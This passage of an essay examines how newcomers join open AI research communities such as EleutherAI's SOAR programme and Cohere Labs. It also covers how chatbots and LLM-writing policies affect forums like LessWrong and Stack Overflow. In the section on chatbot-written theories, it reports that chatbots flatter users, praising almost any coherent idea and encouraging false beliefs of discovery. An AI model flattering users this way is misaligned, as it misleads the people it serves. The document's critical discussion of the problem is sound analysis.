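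The Apache study's findings may not all carry over to interpretability tools. The typical project in the study had about a hundred developers, whereas TransformerLens lists two maintainers and SAELens four. With so few reviewers, a newcomer is less likely to get a second opinion, and one busy maintainer can delay everyone. Apache also runs formal mentoring programmes and expects its projects to hold discussions in public, so its reviewers may be unusually used to explaining themselves. The study also includes only people who had already written a change, so it leaves out anyone who couldn't get the program to work or didn't dare to submit anything.

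Code review also covers only part of what a researcher needs to learn. A reviewer can tell the student that her loader skips a step, but usually won't ask whether her experiment is worth doing, and her conclusion may be wrong even if her code is correct.

### Peers or experts

The Discord is probably the better place for someone who doesn't yet have a project, because a newcomer can join the reading group without having made anything. Other members are likely to be interested in the same questions and may have time to talk about them, but they often can't tell a promising idea from a bad one. A team in which nobody has finished a research project could spend three months on a result that an experienced person would have recognized as a bug.

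On the Slack, a newcomer can reach people who would recognize the bug, but mainly through questions about the software. Asking why an autoencoder won't load is easy, and the software's maintainers want to hear about such problems. Asking a maintainer to supervise a project is a much larger request, and solving the loading problem doesn't make the maintainer more willing to agree. People who can't program well enough to use the tools have even less reason to be on the Slack.

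Gunness describes a role that would fill the gap, called a research manager. This is an experienced member who questions a newcomer's assumptions, introduces them to other researchers and has a good sense of what the whole field is doing. Gunness says such people aren't very common. Neither community can provide one for everyone who joins.

Bloom did some of this work for the Othello post by questioning its assumptions and suggesting what to do next, but only after its author had run the whole experiment and published it. A few people from the Discord could get that far by themselves on a model small enough to study in an afternoon, and a clear write-up would give someone like Bloom something specific to criticize.

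## The Summer of Open AI Research

Since 2025, EleutherAI has offered some newcomers a mentor for a few weeks each summer. In its Summer of Open AI Research, or SOAR, people with little research experience join a project that a named researcher has proposed and will supervise. The programme runs on EleutherAI's Discord server, but people have to apply for it, and in the first year most applicants didn't get in. (The "open AI" in the name means research done openly, and the company OpenAI has nothing to do with it.)

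The idea came up in the server's off-topic channel. In a retrospective from May 2026, EleutherAI recalls that many people, often with no research experience, were joining the server and offering to help with projects, and that it had no way to involve them. Volunteers could see whom to contact on its old list of jobs, but somebody still had to find each of them a task and explain it. The organizers decided to try something like a hackathon, where teams work intensively on a project for a short time.

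### The first edition

EleutherAI's July 2025 announcement, *Summer of Open Science*, gave people two weeks to apply for a programme that would run throughout August. The organizers had no budget. Researchers from EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, the AI safety group Apart and other organizations proposed 12 projects. The organizers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500. After a review they describe as "somewhat chaotic", they accepted 142 people. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants were still active at the end.

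EleutherAI therefore accepted at most 28% of applicants, and more than 350 people who had offered to help did not get a place. MATS, the mentored AI safety programme that Cunningham attended, accepted a smaller share, making about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, or about 5% (MATS, 2026).

About 70% of the people EleutherAI accepted (99 of 142) stayed to the end. The organizers were pleasantly surprised and expected a lower figure the next year. The figure seems good for volunteers, who often stop contributing to projects. Some of the 43 who left may not have chosen to. The average project had about 12 participants, so two average-sized projects would account for 24 of the 43, and 84% of everyone else would have stayed. But EleutherAI doesn't give the sizes of the two projects or say whether their members could move to other teams. It also doesn't define "active",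 so the 99 may include people who did very little.

Some participants kept working after August, often for several months, and their work led to at least four papers. All four were for conference workshops, which are usually easier to get into than the main conference. Two were about music and audio, and one was about how well models that combine images and text handle spatial relations. The fourth, on reducing the false statements that language models present as fact, is the closest to AI safety. The four papers have 27 authors in total, probably including some mentors, so fewer than one in five of the people accepted co-wrote one. EleutherAI says these were the first publications for most of the participants involved. Other teams produced a Python package or a website.

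All these figures come from the organizers, who were recruiting for the second edition when they published them. They report that participants who finished were satisfied, which leaves out the people who dropped out. They also say that SOAR helped participants find jobs and get into other programmes (one became a MATS fellow), and they print five testimonials, all favourable. But they don't compare participants with the applicants they rejected, and some participants might have published without SOAR.

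### What a participant gets

EleutherAI's 2026 programme page, *Summer of Open AI Research*, describes 16 projects and lists the mentors, number of places and steps for each. In one, Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI offered one or two people a study of whether sparse autoencoders find the same features each time they are trained. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If two autoencoders learn different features from the same activations only because their seeds differ, those features are a less reliable guide to the model. One paper had measured how many features autoencoders with different seeds share, and a later study got different results. The participants would train several autoencoders on a small Pythia model, compare their features in more than one way, and write a blog post. If they had time, they would go on to other models and newer kinds of autoencoder.

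The model and the software are free, so an ordinary member of the server could have done all this. But that member would have had to notice that the two studies disagreed, judge that the disagreement was worth a month of work, and decide that a small model would be enough, all of which Paulo had already done.

Participants also had to finish within the programme's five weeks. The project required at least 15 hours a week, or 75 in total. That is enough time for a careful replication but not for an open-ended search, so mentors had to decide in advance what would count as finished. The mentor of a project on hidden influences in prompts would accept good benchmarks and experimental results if the theory remained incomplete, and another mentor was prepared for a report on negative results. EleutherAI also scheduled short talks for the teams to share their progress with each other.

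A mentor who suggests a test expects to hear the result and can ask what went wrong if the newcomer doesn't report back, whereas in a public channel nobody is likely to notice. The mentor also remembers what the newcomer tried last week, so the newcomer doesn't have to explain the whole problem again. One participant from 2025 wrote that working with mentors had taught him to design experiments systematically and to know when to ask questions. Another said that his mentor had introduced him to research beyond the programme's topic.

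EleutherAI lists weekly hours for participants but not for mentors, so it is unclear how much of a mentor's time each participant gets. Paulo mentored four of the 2026 projects, which had up to 12 places in total. Mike Smith also mentored four, though he always shared the work with others.

Most participants also have teammates. Mika Okamoto and Ansel Erol of the Georgia Institute of Technology wanted two to six people to study whether language models that promise to follow a rule actually follow it when they place an order or email a supplier. One person could build the imitation ordering system while another wrote the program that checks each order against the rule. They would depend on each other's work and know whom to ask if it was late. They could also settle small problems themselves and take only the hard ones to the mentor. This is still distributed mentorship, but it comes from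 a few people who all know the project.

### The second edition

EleutherAI admits to "rookie mistakes" in 2025 and says it took steps to address them, but doesn't say what they were. One likely change is smaller teams.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 12 | 16 |
| Applications | More than 500 | Not published |
| Participants | 142 accepted | 26 to 71 places advertised |
| Average per project | About 12 | At most 4 or 5 |
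| Active at the end | 99 | Not published |
| Workshop papers | At least 4 | 3 by early October |

Even if every team had filled up, the second edition would have had only half as many participants as the first. But the advertised limits may not have been strict. One project, on connecting astronomical measurements to a language model, offered one or two places, yet it led to *The Great Chat in the Sky* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has 14 authors. Five were listed as mentors, and some of the other nine may have been outside collaborators rather than participants.

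A second paper is about whether models trained on astronomical data can predict when they will fail. The third is closer to AI safety and is about inoculation prompts, instructions that developers add during training to stop a model from picking up bad habits such as flattery. Its first author, Avyukth Nilajagi, was the project's mentor, so newcomers don't necessarily lead SOAR papers. The project built on exploratory work from another mentored programme, SPAR, which is also remote and part-time, but larger and longer than SOAR. In its autumn 2025 round, SPAR offered more than 80 projects lasting about three months, with participants working 5 to 20 hours a week.

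EleutherAI classifies nine of the 2026 projects as interpretability and three as safety. The other four are applications, including a singing synthesizer and a system for editing drone footage. Someone who wants to work on AI safety could find a suitable project, but SOAR is a general introduction to AI research.

### Cohere Labs and its roles

Cohere Labs, the research arm of Cohere, also runs a Discord community. It has no admissions process like SOAR's, but it gives members roles as they become more involved. According to Cohere Labs' server guide, everyone starts as a Member, who can take part in conversations and attend events, and the most active become Regulars. Leads volunteer to run programmes for other members, with support from Cohere Labs staff. Anyone can propose a new initiative, and those whose proposals succeed become Organizers.

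The Regular role shows newcomers who is often around, which helps them decide whom to ask. But it rewards activity, and newcomers could easily mistake it for a sign of expertise.

Leads probably help newcomers more, because they set up activities that people can join. Cohere Labs (2025) announced four new programmes in its July newsletter, on subjects from search to AI agents. A long-standing group for beginners was also starting a series on the basics of natural language processing. One lead of the machine-learning theory programme was a research assistant at the University of Cambridge, so members could meet a working researcher there without applying.

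That summer the community also held a summer school with speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta and the French research institute INRIA. Cohere Labs introduced it by saying that the future of machine learning "isn't gated by credentials, borders, or budgets", and promised participants a certificate of attendance. Lectures can stay open because a speaker does the same work for a thousand listeners as for ten, while a mentor who has to read each participant's code can't take on that many.

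Members may also publish with the affiliation "Cohere Labs Community", which gives people outside universities and companies an affiliation to list on their papers. Those who publish with no other affiliation receive a special role, Community Researcher, which gives them some recognition for publishing without an institution. However, they receive the role only after they have published, whereas SOAR participants get help before there is a paper.

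*Managing the Stochastic* (2025), a paper on AI systems for software engineering, thanks the Cohere Labs community in its acknowledgements for a "welcoming and energizing environment", and two named people for guidance on the formal parts. This is only one author's experience, but it fits the difference between the two models. An open community can offer everyone company and encouragement, while detailed guidance tends to come from particular people.

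### Whether an open community should select

EleutherAI lets anyone join its community, but SOAR is selective. Anyone may apply, and EleutherAI says research experience isn't necessary, but it chooses people by their ability to contribute to a project. Almost every 2026 project required experience with Python, and most required some knowledge of PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. A project on how models represent galaxies required no astronomy, but the people running it wanted applicants who could debug research code and work on remote machines. Such applicants can already program but are new to research. They are much like the people who were already most likely to do well on the server, and SOAR does little for those who still need to learn the basics.

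Time is another barrier. The galaxy project required 20 to 30 hours a week, which is hard to combine with a full-time job, and EleutherAI doesn't mention any payment. MATS, by comparison, pays fellows a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks. One SOAR project required only six hours a week, so some people with jobs could take part, but they had fewer projects to choose from.

Even before SOAR, researchers on the server decided which strangers to answer and which volunteers to trust with a task, and they probably favoured people confident enough to approach them. An application form is easier for a shy person than a message to a project leader, and it ensures that somebody considers their offer to help. Applicants EleutherAI rejects can still read the channels, ask questions and join other projects.

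Server members who aren't in SOAR could still lose out if mentors spent time on it that they would otherwise have spent answering questions in public. The effect is probably small, because most of the mentors come from elsewhere. Of the 16 projects in 2026, 13 list an institution other than EleutherAI, and many of those researchers might never have answered a stranger's question on the server. If the teams' channels are public, lurkers can also follow each project from beginning to end, but EleutherAI doesn't say whether they are.

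Selecting applicants seems justified, because a mentor with 50 volunteers would spend the five weeks answering introductory questions. But SOAR solves only a small part of the problem that led to it, since the first edition turned away more than 350 people and the second advertised fewer places. EleutherAI also publishes the project descriptions, many of which include reading lists and warm-up exercises that rejected applicants can do without a mentor, such as running a model on five simple reasoning problems.

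The harder problem is choosing the right people. MATS found that, in three cohorts, the information in its applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of its fellows. Applicants who did well on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, but their scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. This may be partly because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. If nearly all of them did well on the test, differences in their scores would be too small to predict much. Even so, MATS puts far more work into selection than EleutherAI could with no budget and a large number of applications, so EleutherAI probably rejected many people who would have done as well as those it accepted.

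EleutherAI could test whether SOAR works by having mentors draw lots among applicants who seem equally promising. This would make the mentors' choices little worse. A year later, EleutherAI could ask both the applicants who got a place and those who didn't what they had done since.

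## Messages written by chatbots, and questions chatbots now answer

EleutherAI could screen applicants to SOAR, but on an open server strangers can post first and moderators respond afterwards. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some strangers have posted theories that a chatbot wrote or encouraged. Newcomers with ordinary questions can now ask a chatbot instead, and may never post. As a result, a server could receive more messages that are tiring to read and fewer easy questions.

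### Theories that come from a chatbot

In *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people*, Gunness writes that people come to research servers with "nonsense ideas" and want validation, usually after ChatGPT or a similar program has guided them there. Moderators ban them. Gunness gives no numbers, but worries that these ideas could take over whole servers if nobody controlled quality.

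In 2025, LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were claiming to have discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a language model. Raemon suspected that the models were recommending LessWrong as a place to post. Spending ten minutes on each of these users' posts would take a moderator 100 to 200 minutes a day.

Raemon asked for a post that would talk these people out of their beliefs. One attempt, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, explains why chatbots encourage them. Developers train a chatbot partly on which replies people like, and the underlying model is very good at inferring from small clues what a particular person wants to hear. Someone who writes like a researcher close to a discovery will get the replies that such a researcher's assistant might give in a film. The post says that a chatbot will call almost any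 coherent idea good. Telling it to be "brutally honest" doesn't help much, since it may then criticise good and bad ideas alike.

Most fanfiction reviews were encouraging too, but other readers could see them and disagree, whereas a chatbot can encourage someone in private for weeks.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a September 2025 post by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, suggests three checks. First, people should give their work to a different model with no memory of them, without saying whose it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to put on the answer. They shouldn't take a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which may persuade them to ignore the criticism. Next, they should turn the idea into a prediction that could fail, register it publicly and run the experiment. They should wait until after the experiment to write the shortest version they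 can and ask other people for feedback.

The two posts disagree about whether a model can judge an idea. Hiding the author's identity removes one obvious reason for flattery, so the first check is probably worth the few minutes it takes. But it works better for rejecting ideas than for confirming them, because an author can check the algebra if a fresh model finds an error in it, but learns little from a favourable verdict.

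Commenters criticised the second check for making science look like a list of hoops to jump through. One pointed out that researchers often do useful work without a hypothesis or an experiment of their own. This commenter proposed asking whether the author knows the current state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. That is a better test, but people who have never worked with researchers will struggle to apply it to themselves. They could learn the standard on a research server, if its members were willing to talk to them.

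### What a newcomer can show instead

Before chatbots, a clear and well-organized message was fairly good evidence that the sender had put some thought into it. Suppose, as an invented example, that strangers send a server 1,000 theories, of which 50 are worth discussing, and that 40 of those 50 are fluently written. If only 10% of the other 950 are fluent, a member who reads all the fluent messages will read 135 and find 40 good ones, or 30%. If chatbots make 90% of the bad messages fluent, the member must read 895 to find the same 40, or 4.5%. That is slightly worse than the 5% expected from choosing messages at random, so it makes sense for readers to become suspicious of polished writing.

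*So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* reports that experienced readers stop reading when they recognize a chatbot's style. It advises people to write without any help, and claims readers will forgive broken English more easily than a chatbot's English. This advice is awkward for people who write in a second language, since a chatbot would otherwise be an obvious way to make their ideas easier to follow.

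LessWrong at first tried to require the effort directly. Under its 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, authors had to spend at least one minute on every 50 words that a model had helped them write, and leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. A note on the policy barred first-time writers from using any AI text. But moderators can't see how long an author spent editing, and they later admitted that they had enforced the rules mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

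In March 2026 LessWrong replaced these rules. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* argues that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. If a model wrote a claim, the author may be unable to tell a reader why they are so confident in it. Authors must now use a labelled block for any text that a model wrote or substantially edited. Software rejects posts that look too much like a model's writing, including those by established users.

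Neel Nanda objected in the comments because he thought the policy would force him to label several of his widely read posts as a model's work, including his guide to becoming an interpretability researcher. He often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini model turn the recording into prose that resembles his earlier writing, and then edits the result. The moderators replied that his posts were fine, since their detector gave all of them a score of zero and he stood behind their content. A newcomer whose first post triggers the detector can't settle the doubt with a comment as a well-known researcher can, because the newcomer has no earlier work to point to.

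The detector may also become less useful. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, a moderator said that AI-written submissions had become much harder to recognize in the previous month or two.

A newcomer therefore needs to show something harder to fake than good prose. Gunness recommends starting with code, relevant papers or a strong write-up, because ideas alone, especially a newcomer's, rarely attract collaborators. Of these, the write-up has probably lost the most value. A reader can at least run the code, whoever wrote it, and LessWrong's policy doesn't require authors to label model-written code.

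A replicated result is better still, because the reader already knows roughly what it should be and can check it faster than a new theory of intelligence. In Cunningham and colleagues' paper, the autoencoder's reconstruction raised the small model's perplexity from 25 to 40. If a newcomer posts a notebook that gets 41, an interpretability researcher can see almost immediately that the newcomer probably did something right, and if it gets 90, they have a specific problem to discuss.

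Chatbots can now also write much replication code, so a working notebook is weaker evidence than it once was of what its author understands. Asking the author a few questions would reveal more. Somebody who has struggled with the data can usually explain in a sentence why they left out the first token of each text. But asking questions takes up an expert's time, which is what the newcomer was trying to earn.

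Gunness suggests that members of learning servers could vouch for people who are ready for research. Requiring published papers would be a "catch-22", because newcomers come to research servers for help with their first paper. Vouching would save experts some time and give newcomers a reason to spend a few months answering questions on a beginners' server, but it would also make an open community depend more on whom people already know. Gunness also sees this tension, noting that experts mostly find these servers by word of mouth, which makes the servers hard to discover but keeps out some of the bad theories.

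### Stack Overflow and Reddit after ChatGPT

Public question-and-answer sites provide the best evidence on newcomers who ask a chatbot first. Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions, is the most studied. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), a preprint by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, compared its weekly activity with that of four other platforms that ChatGPT was less likely to have affected. Relative to those platforms, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% after ChatGPT's release. The estimate for questions alone was about 11%, with weaker statistical support. Votes on posts hardly changed, which suggests that the site hadn't lost only its worst posts. In the published version, from 2024, the estimated fall in activity is 25%.

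*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found that answers on the site fell from 543,533 before ChatGPT's release to 425,391 after it, a drop of 22%. Questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%. The study had no comparison group, so some of this decline might have happened anyway. Still, the site seems to have lost both people who ask and people who answer, and a community needs both. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research in which the losses were greatest among newer users with few social ties to the site, while experienced contributors stayed active.

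The remaining questions have become harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 54,600 randomly chosen questions about the programming language Python, posted from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after.

| Difficulty | Share of questions before ChatGPT | Share three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 6.7% |
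| Intermediate | 53% | 35% |
| Advanced | About 15% | 53.8% |

These figures are shares, so they don't show that the number of advanced questions rose. If the total number of questions fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too, because 53.8% of the new total would be less than 15% of the original one.

Han and colleagues also argue that the decline in basic questions is concentrated in subjects with plenty of material for a model to learn from. This would matter for interpretability, a small field whose tools few people have written about. But their estimates for the two groups of subjects are too close to support the claim strongly. After ChatGPT's release, the trend in the share of basic questions became more negative by 0.13 percentage points a week in the well-covered subjects and by 0.11 in the others, though only the first change was statistically significant.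 Newcomers may be taking basic questions about obscure tools to chatbots at nearly the same rate as questions about well-known ones, even if the answers are worse.

Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities, seems to have held up better. In a 2024 study, Burtch, Lee and Chen compared its developer communities with the same communities a year earlier and found no decline. They suggested that people go to such places for recognition and shared experience as well as answers, so more social communities should lose less to chatbots. Gao and Hahn, however, found a decline in Reddit advice communities and raised the possibility that people will confide in a chatbot because it doesn't judge them.

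Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, set these and other estimates, including one by Xue and colleagues, beside their own:

| Study | What it compared | Change in activity |
|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024 | Stack Overflow with other websites | −25% |
| Xue and colleagues, 2026 | Groups within Stack Overflow | −14% |
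| Gao and Hahn, 2025 | 17 Reddit advice communities with the previous year | −8.3% |
| Burtch and colleagues, 2024 | Reddit developer communities with the previous year | No decline |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 26 Reddit information communities with 90 hobby communities | +5.1% |

Ibrahim and Zaki counted posts in communities such as those for legal advice and technical support from December 2022 to May 2023, and compared them with the same months a year earlier. They then subtracted the change in hobby communities, such as the one for knitting, where they thought a chatbot was a less plausible substitute. Their results rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. They also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing at different rates. Posts in communities for idle curiosity,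 for example, fell by 18% relative to the hobby groups after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling at about that rate.

This is a good reason to distrust small estimates for Reddit, but a weaker reason to doubt the decline on Stack Overflow, because Ibrahim and Zaki measured the earlier drift between Reddit communities. The hobby communities may also have lost some questions to ChatGPT, which can answer questions such as why a houseplant is dying, and that would hide a similar loss elsewhere. The main comparison also ends only six months after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people were used to asking a chatbot questions.

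Ibrahim and Zaki also checked whether chatbots had started writing the posts and replies. Using AI detectors on text from as late as November 2025, they estimated that AI-written posts had risen by two to three percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones. They found no such difference in the replies, which suggests that people were still writing them.

Newcomers to a research server often need to know why a piece of code fails, like programmers on Stack Overflow, and they may also want company and collaborators, like Reddit users. Both explanations for what happened on Reddit could apply here. Newcomers embarrassed by a basic question have a good reason to ask a chatbot, and they may still come to the server to meet researchers.

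This would have some of the same effect as EleutherAI's rule against beginner questions, without moderators turning anyone away, and experts might find the channels more interesting. But easy questions also gave people who had only just learned something a chance to explain it. If 7% of questions are basic instead of 33%, the student who recently fixed her dead features will find fewer that she can answer.

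### What to ask a chatbot

In advice he updated in September 2025, Nanda said that language models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, and that newcomers who don't use them regularly are probably missing out. He recommended giving the model the relevant paper or source code, because it answers much better with that material. He also recommended a setting in Google's interface that shows two answers to each question side by side.

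In one of Nanda's exercises, the newcomer loads a survey of the field into the model, describes a technique from memory and asks what is missing or wrong, then tries again until the description is right. To avoid flattery, Nanda suggested telling the model that somebody else wrote the description, that it seems wrong, and that the newcomer wants to give the writer honest feedback. This is the precaution eggsyntax recommends, but it is safer here because the newcomer can check the model's corrections against the survey.

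Nanda thought newcomers should also rely heavily on models for writing code, and use them to find out whether somebody has already tried an idea. He credited better models with much of the improvement he had seen in the people he mentored. He recommended asking a model to criticize a paper but not letting it write the whole thing. He expected all this advice to go out of date quickly.

Even so, Nanda told newcomers to make finding a mentor a major priority, and said he had been surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. Novices often become convinced of a research idea before they have learned to doubt bad ones, and a mentor can press them to drop an idea that isn't working. A chatbot that adapts to what the user wants is badly suited to this. Until newcomers develop better judgement, he advised them to take their research questions from a mentor or extend a published paper.

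Gunness calls Anthropic's Opus model a "million dollar tutor" and recommends replicating papers with its help, then asking other people when the model can't help any further. Gunness also points out that a model isn't much use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. On a server, a newcomer can come across the right question by reading an argument between other people.

### What is left for other people

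A chatbot can already replace much of a server's help with syntax, definitions and paper summaries. It answers immediately, and nobody gets tired of the question. Given the code, it could probably have suggested most of what the four members told the student about her dead features. But it wouldn't have known that a member had seen the same fault the week before in an experiment nobody had written up.

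Some of this ability comes from public answers. According to Han and colleagues, early language models relied heavily on questions and answers from Stack Overflow and its sister sites, which were a core part of EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile. When a newcomer solves a problem in a private conversation with a chatbot, the next person who searches can't find the solution, and other members can't correct it.

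It is harder to get a reliable answer from a chatbot about whether a question is worth a month of work. The advice from 2025 is fairly pessimistic. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* says models stop being reliable "exactly at the point where you try to do anything original".

That limit may not last. On Stack Overflow, the shares of both basic and intermediate questions have fallen, as one would expect if people were trusting models with steadily harder problems. Replying to a sceptical commenter, eggsyntax cited studies in which judges who didn't know the source rated models' research ideas at least as highly as people's. Anthropic's *Vibe physics*, an essay by a scientist, describes models' rapid progress in mathematics, from a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 to the gold-medal standard a year later. The scientist believes that models are not far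 from carrying out research from beginning to end.

The same essay gives less credit to the early attempts to automate whole projects, because they seem to run hundreds or thousands of trials and then present the best one as interesting. Newcomers have to find a problem without knowing that it has an answer or that anybody wants one, whereas a competition problem guarantees both. But many human advisers aren't very good at finding good problems either, and a model could be more useful than a channel full of other beginners without matching Nanda. If models learn to tell people plainly that an idea is bad, fewer hopeless theories could reach the servers, as Gunness half expects.

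Better models would do less to replace a reputation. A recommendation for a job or a mentored programme is useful because the person giving it has watched the newcomer work and puts their own name to it. As chatbots make it easier to produce an impressive paper, employers may want such recommendations more. The effect of encouragement may also depend on who gives it. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an experiment in which people found the same supportive message less helpful once they knew that an AI had written it.

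Chatbots can now do some of the work that collaborators did. A newcomer with a capable model can run experiments that once needed a small team, which helps people who can't find teammates. But project leaders can use the same models. Golding joined EleutherAI's work by scraping data and Prester by writing JavaScript, and a project leader might now give either task to a chatbot. Newcomers could then find it harder to join a project, even though the skills for a first task are easier to learn.

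## Who gets no answer

The people who have described their start on EleutherAI's server, such as Golding and Prester, all managed to get involved. Many others presumably did not. A community can fail a newcomer in four ways: she may never ask her question, ask it and get no reply, get a reply she can't use, or get good answers for months without anyone inviting her into a project. Only the unanswered question is easy to find afterwards, because a question she never asked leaves nothing to find, and an exchange in which somebody replied looks like a success even if it didn't help her.

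### People who never ask

In *On open-science research labs on discord, and getting more people*, Gunness lists five things that go wrong when people join research servers:

- Some newcomers look at the projects, decide they are all too difficult and leave, although they could have helped if they had spent a week on one.
- Some feel like impostors and never ask for help.
- People who are new to Discord find the number of options overwhelming and leave.
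- Many people join and then say and do nothing.
- Some members describe their projects so badly that nobody knows how to help, and then leave themselves.

This is one participant's observation, without counts, and the explanations are partly guesses. Gunness suspects that the people who join and do nothing have a poor work ethic, but other members can't tell them apart from the people who feel like impostors.

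Members of online groups commonly read without posting. Preece, Nonnecke and Andrews (2004) cite a study in which these lurkers made up 45.5% of health support communities and 82% of software support communities, with individual groups ranging from 0% to 99%. EleutherAI's server may be near the top of that range, since the 200 or so members now active each month would be about 1% of the 22,000 it reportedly had in early 2023. But many of those accounts probably belong to people who visited once and forgot about it, so the number who read the discussions without posting could be much smaller.

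Some people have more reason to keep quiet than others. In *Paradise Unplugged* (2016), Ford, Smith and colleagues report that only 5.8% of contributors to Stack Overflow were women, a wider gender gap than in programming generally. They interviewed 22 women, including some who had never contributed and one of the site's 100 highest-ranked users of all time, and identified 14 barriers to contributing. Including non-contributors was useful because studies of posted messages miss them. But interviews with 22 women can't show how many women each barrier stops, or whether it also stops men.

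### When silence is a choice

Many lurkers may be content. In *Leveraging community support and platform affordances*, Ghosh and Aragon (2024) surveyed 369 people and interviewed 16 to study silent members of two fan fiction sites, Fanfiction.net and Archive of Our Own. The common reasons for staying silent were low self-confidence, difficult circumstances at home or work, and feeling no pressure to do more. One respondent wrote that someone has to be the audience, "and I'm fine with that".

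Silent members also learned by watching. One reader admired a reviewer who went through each chapter almost paragraph by paragraph, and wrote their own first review the same way. Another was afraid to post in English, their second language, until they learned that a favourite author was Korean and also wrote in a second language. Ghosh and Aragon call this incidental mentorship, in which an active member becomes a role model for people they have never noticed, without doing any extra work. They also warn that pushing lurkers to take part before they are ready may drive them away and exhaust the members doing the pushing.

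The study shows that incidental mentorship happens, but not how often. Ghosh and Aragon describe their interviewees as once silent and now active, so watching had worked for them. The survey did reach people who had never taken part publicly, who made up 12.2% of respondents, or about 45 people, though another figure in the paper implies that only 19 had remained silent. However, Ghosh and Aragon recruited current members through posts on Tumblr, another social site, so they missed everyone who had given up and probably heard from unusually sociable lurkers.

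Low self-confidence is also very close to what Gunness calls imposter syndrome. Presumably, at least some of the silent fans wanted to join in sooner.

Staying silent probably hurts a would-be researcher more than it hurts a fan. A reader on a fan fiction site gets the story, which may be all they came for. Someone who only reads a research channel may learn a lot, but finds no co-authors and nobody who can recommend them for a job. Lurkers on the fan fiction sites could also see that it was safe for first-time authors to post. One interviewee said beginners got as much love as popular writers. On a research server, lurkers are more likely to see a newcomer's idea get little response, and may decide their own would do no better.

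### Questions that get no reply

Newcomers who do post seem less likely than established members to get a reply. Arguello and colleagues found this in *Talk to me* (2006), a study of 6,172 messages in eight Usenet newsgroups. Of those messages, 27% got no response, which is close to the rates in software chat rooms. Messages were more likely to get a reply if they kept to the group's subject, asked a question, introduced the writer or used simpler language.

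Burke, Kraut and Joyce (2010), in *Membership Claims and Requests*, studied only newcomers. They collected 11,889 opening messages from 99 newsgroups about health, hobbies, politics and technical subjects, and found that 39% got no reply. Of the newcomers who got at least one reply, 45.5% posted in the group again, compared with 16.7% of those who got none. Overall, about a third came back, which is close to the result from *Talk to me* that Kraut, Wang and colleagues (2008) cite in *Beyond Information*, where 68% of newcomers never appeared again after their first post.

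Newcomers who got a reply were nearly three times as likely to return, but the reply may not have caused the whole difference. People who care about a subject probably write better messages and would be more likely to come back anyway. Joyce and Kraut found a similar pattern in a 2006 study, and wrote that they could not definitely call it causal because they had not run an experiment.

Better evidence comes from a site where members share bargains. On 20 October 2016, the site began using a notice above the comment box on every newcomer's first post to ask readers to help the new member "by posting tips or just thank them for their deal". Pethig, Hoehle and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Toward Newcomers and Contributions to Online Communities*, compared the change in posts that carried the notice with the change in posts that didn't. They estimate that the notice brought newcomers 54%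 more comments and made them 10% more likely to post another deal within a year.

That is a far smaller effect than the newsgroup figures suggest. The two studies don't measure quite the same thing, since Burke and colleagues compared no reply with at least one, while many of the bargains would have attracted comments without the notice. A first reply may well matter more than later ones. Even so, much of the difference in the newsgroups probably existed before anyone replied.

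The kind of reply seems to matter as well. Kraut and colleagues followed 28,869 newcomers to 98 newsgroups and found that welcoming, inclusive language helped them form a lasting connection with the group, and that the social status of the person who replied also had an effect. Newcomers who had already answered other people's messages were more likely to get replies. On a research server, this would favour someone who had started by answering simple questions, if people there still ask enough of them.

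#### How the wording changes the odds

Burke and colleagues also ran two experiments on what newcomers write. They took opening messages (at least a year old in the first experiment), prepared different versions of each, and posted one version of each from a new account. This separated the effect of the wording from that of the person.

| What the message contained | Example | Effect on the number of replies |
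|---|---|---|
| A statement that the writer had been reading the group | "I've been reading here for the last month" | 46% more |
| A statement that the writer shared the members' situation | "My son has cerebral-palsy" | No clear effect |
| A specific question | "Are there any other good recipes using chicken paws?" | 55% more |
| An open-ended question | "Wondering whether others have used chicken paws" | No clear effect |

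The gains are imprecise because each experiment used fewer than 300 messages. Saying that one has been reading the channel could have almost no effect on replies, or it could double them. Burke and colleagues also counted replies rather than unanswered messages, so some of the extra replies may have gone to people who would have got an answer anyway. But lurkers can honestly mention their reading in a few seconds, and they get some credit for time they have already spent.

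The advice may be less useful on technical servers. In the larger study, Burke and colleagues write that such statements reduced replies in technical groups by 18% compared with the average. The average effect was a 38% gain, so their coefficients still imply about 13% more replies in technical groups (1.38 × 0.82 ≈ 1.13). A newcomer to an interpretability channel should probably spend more effort on the question than on the introduction.

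#### How much it matters who asks

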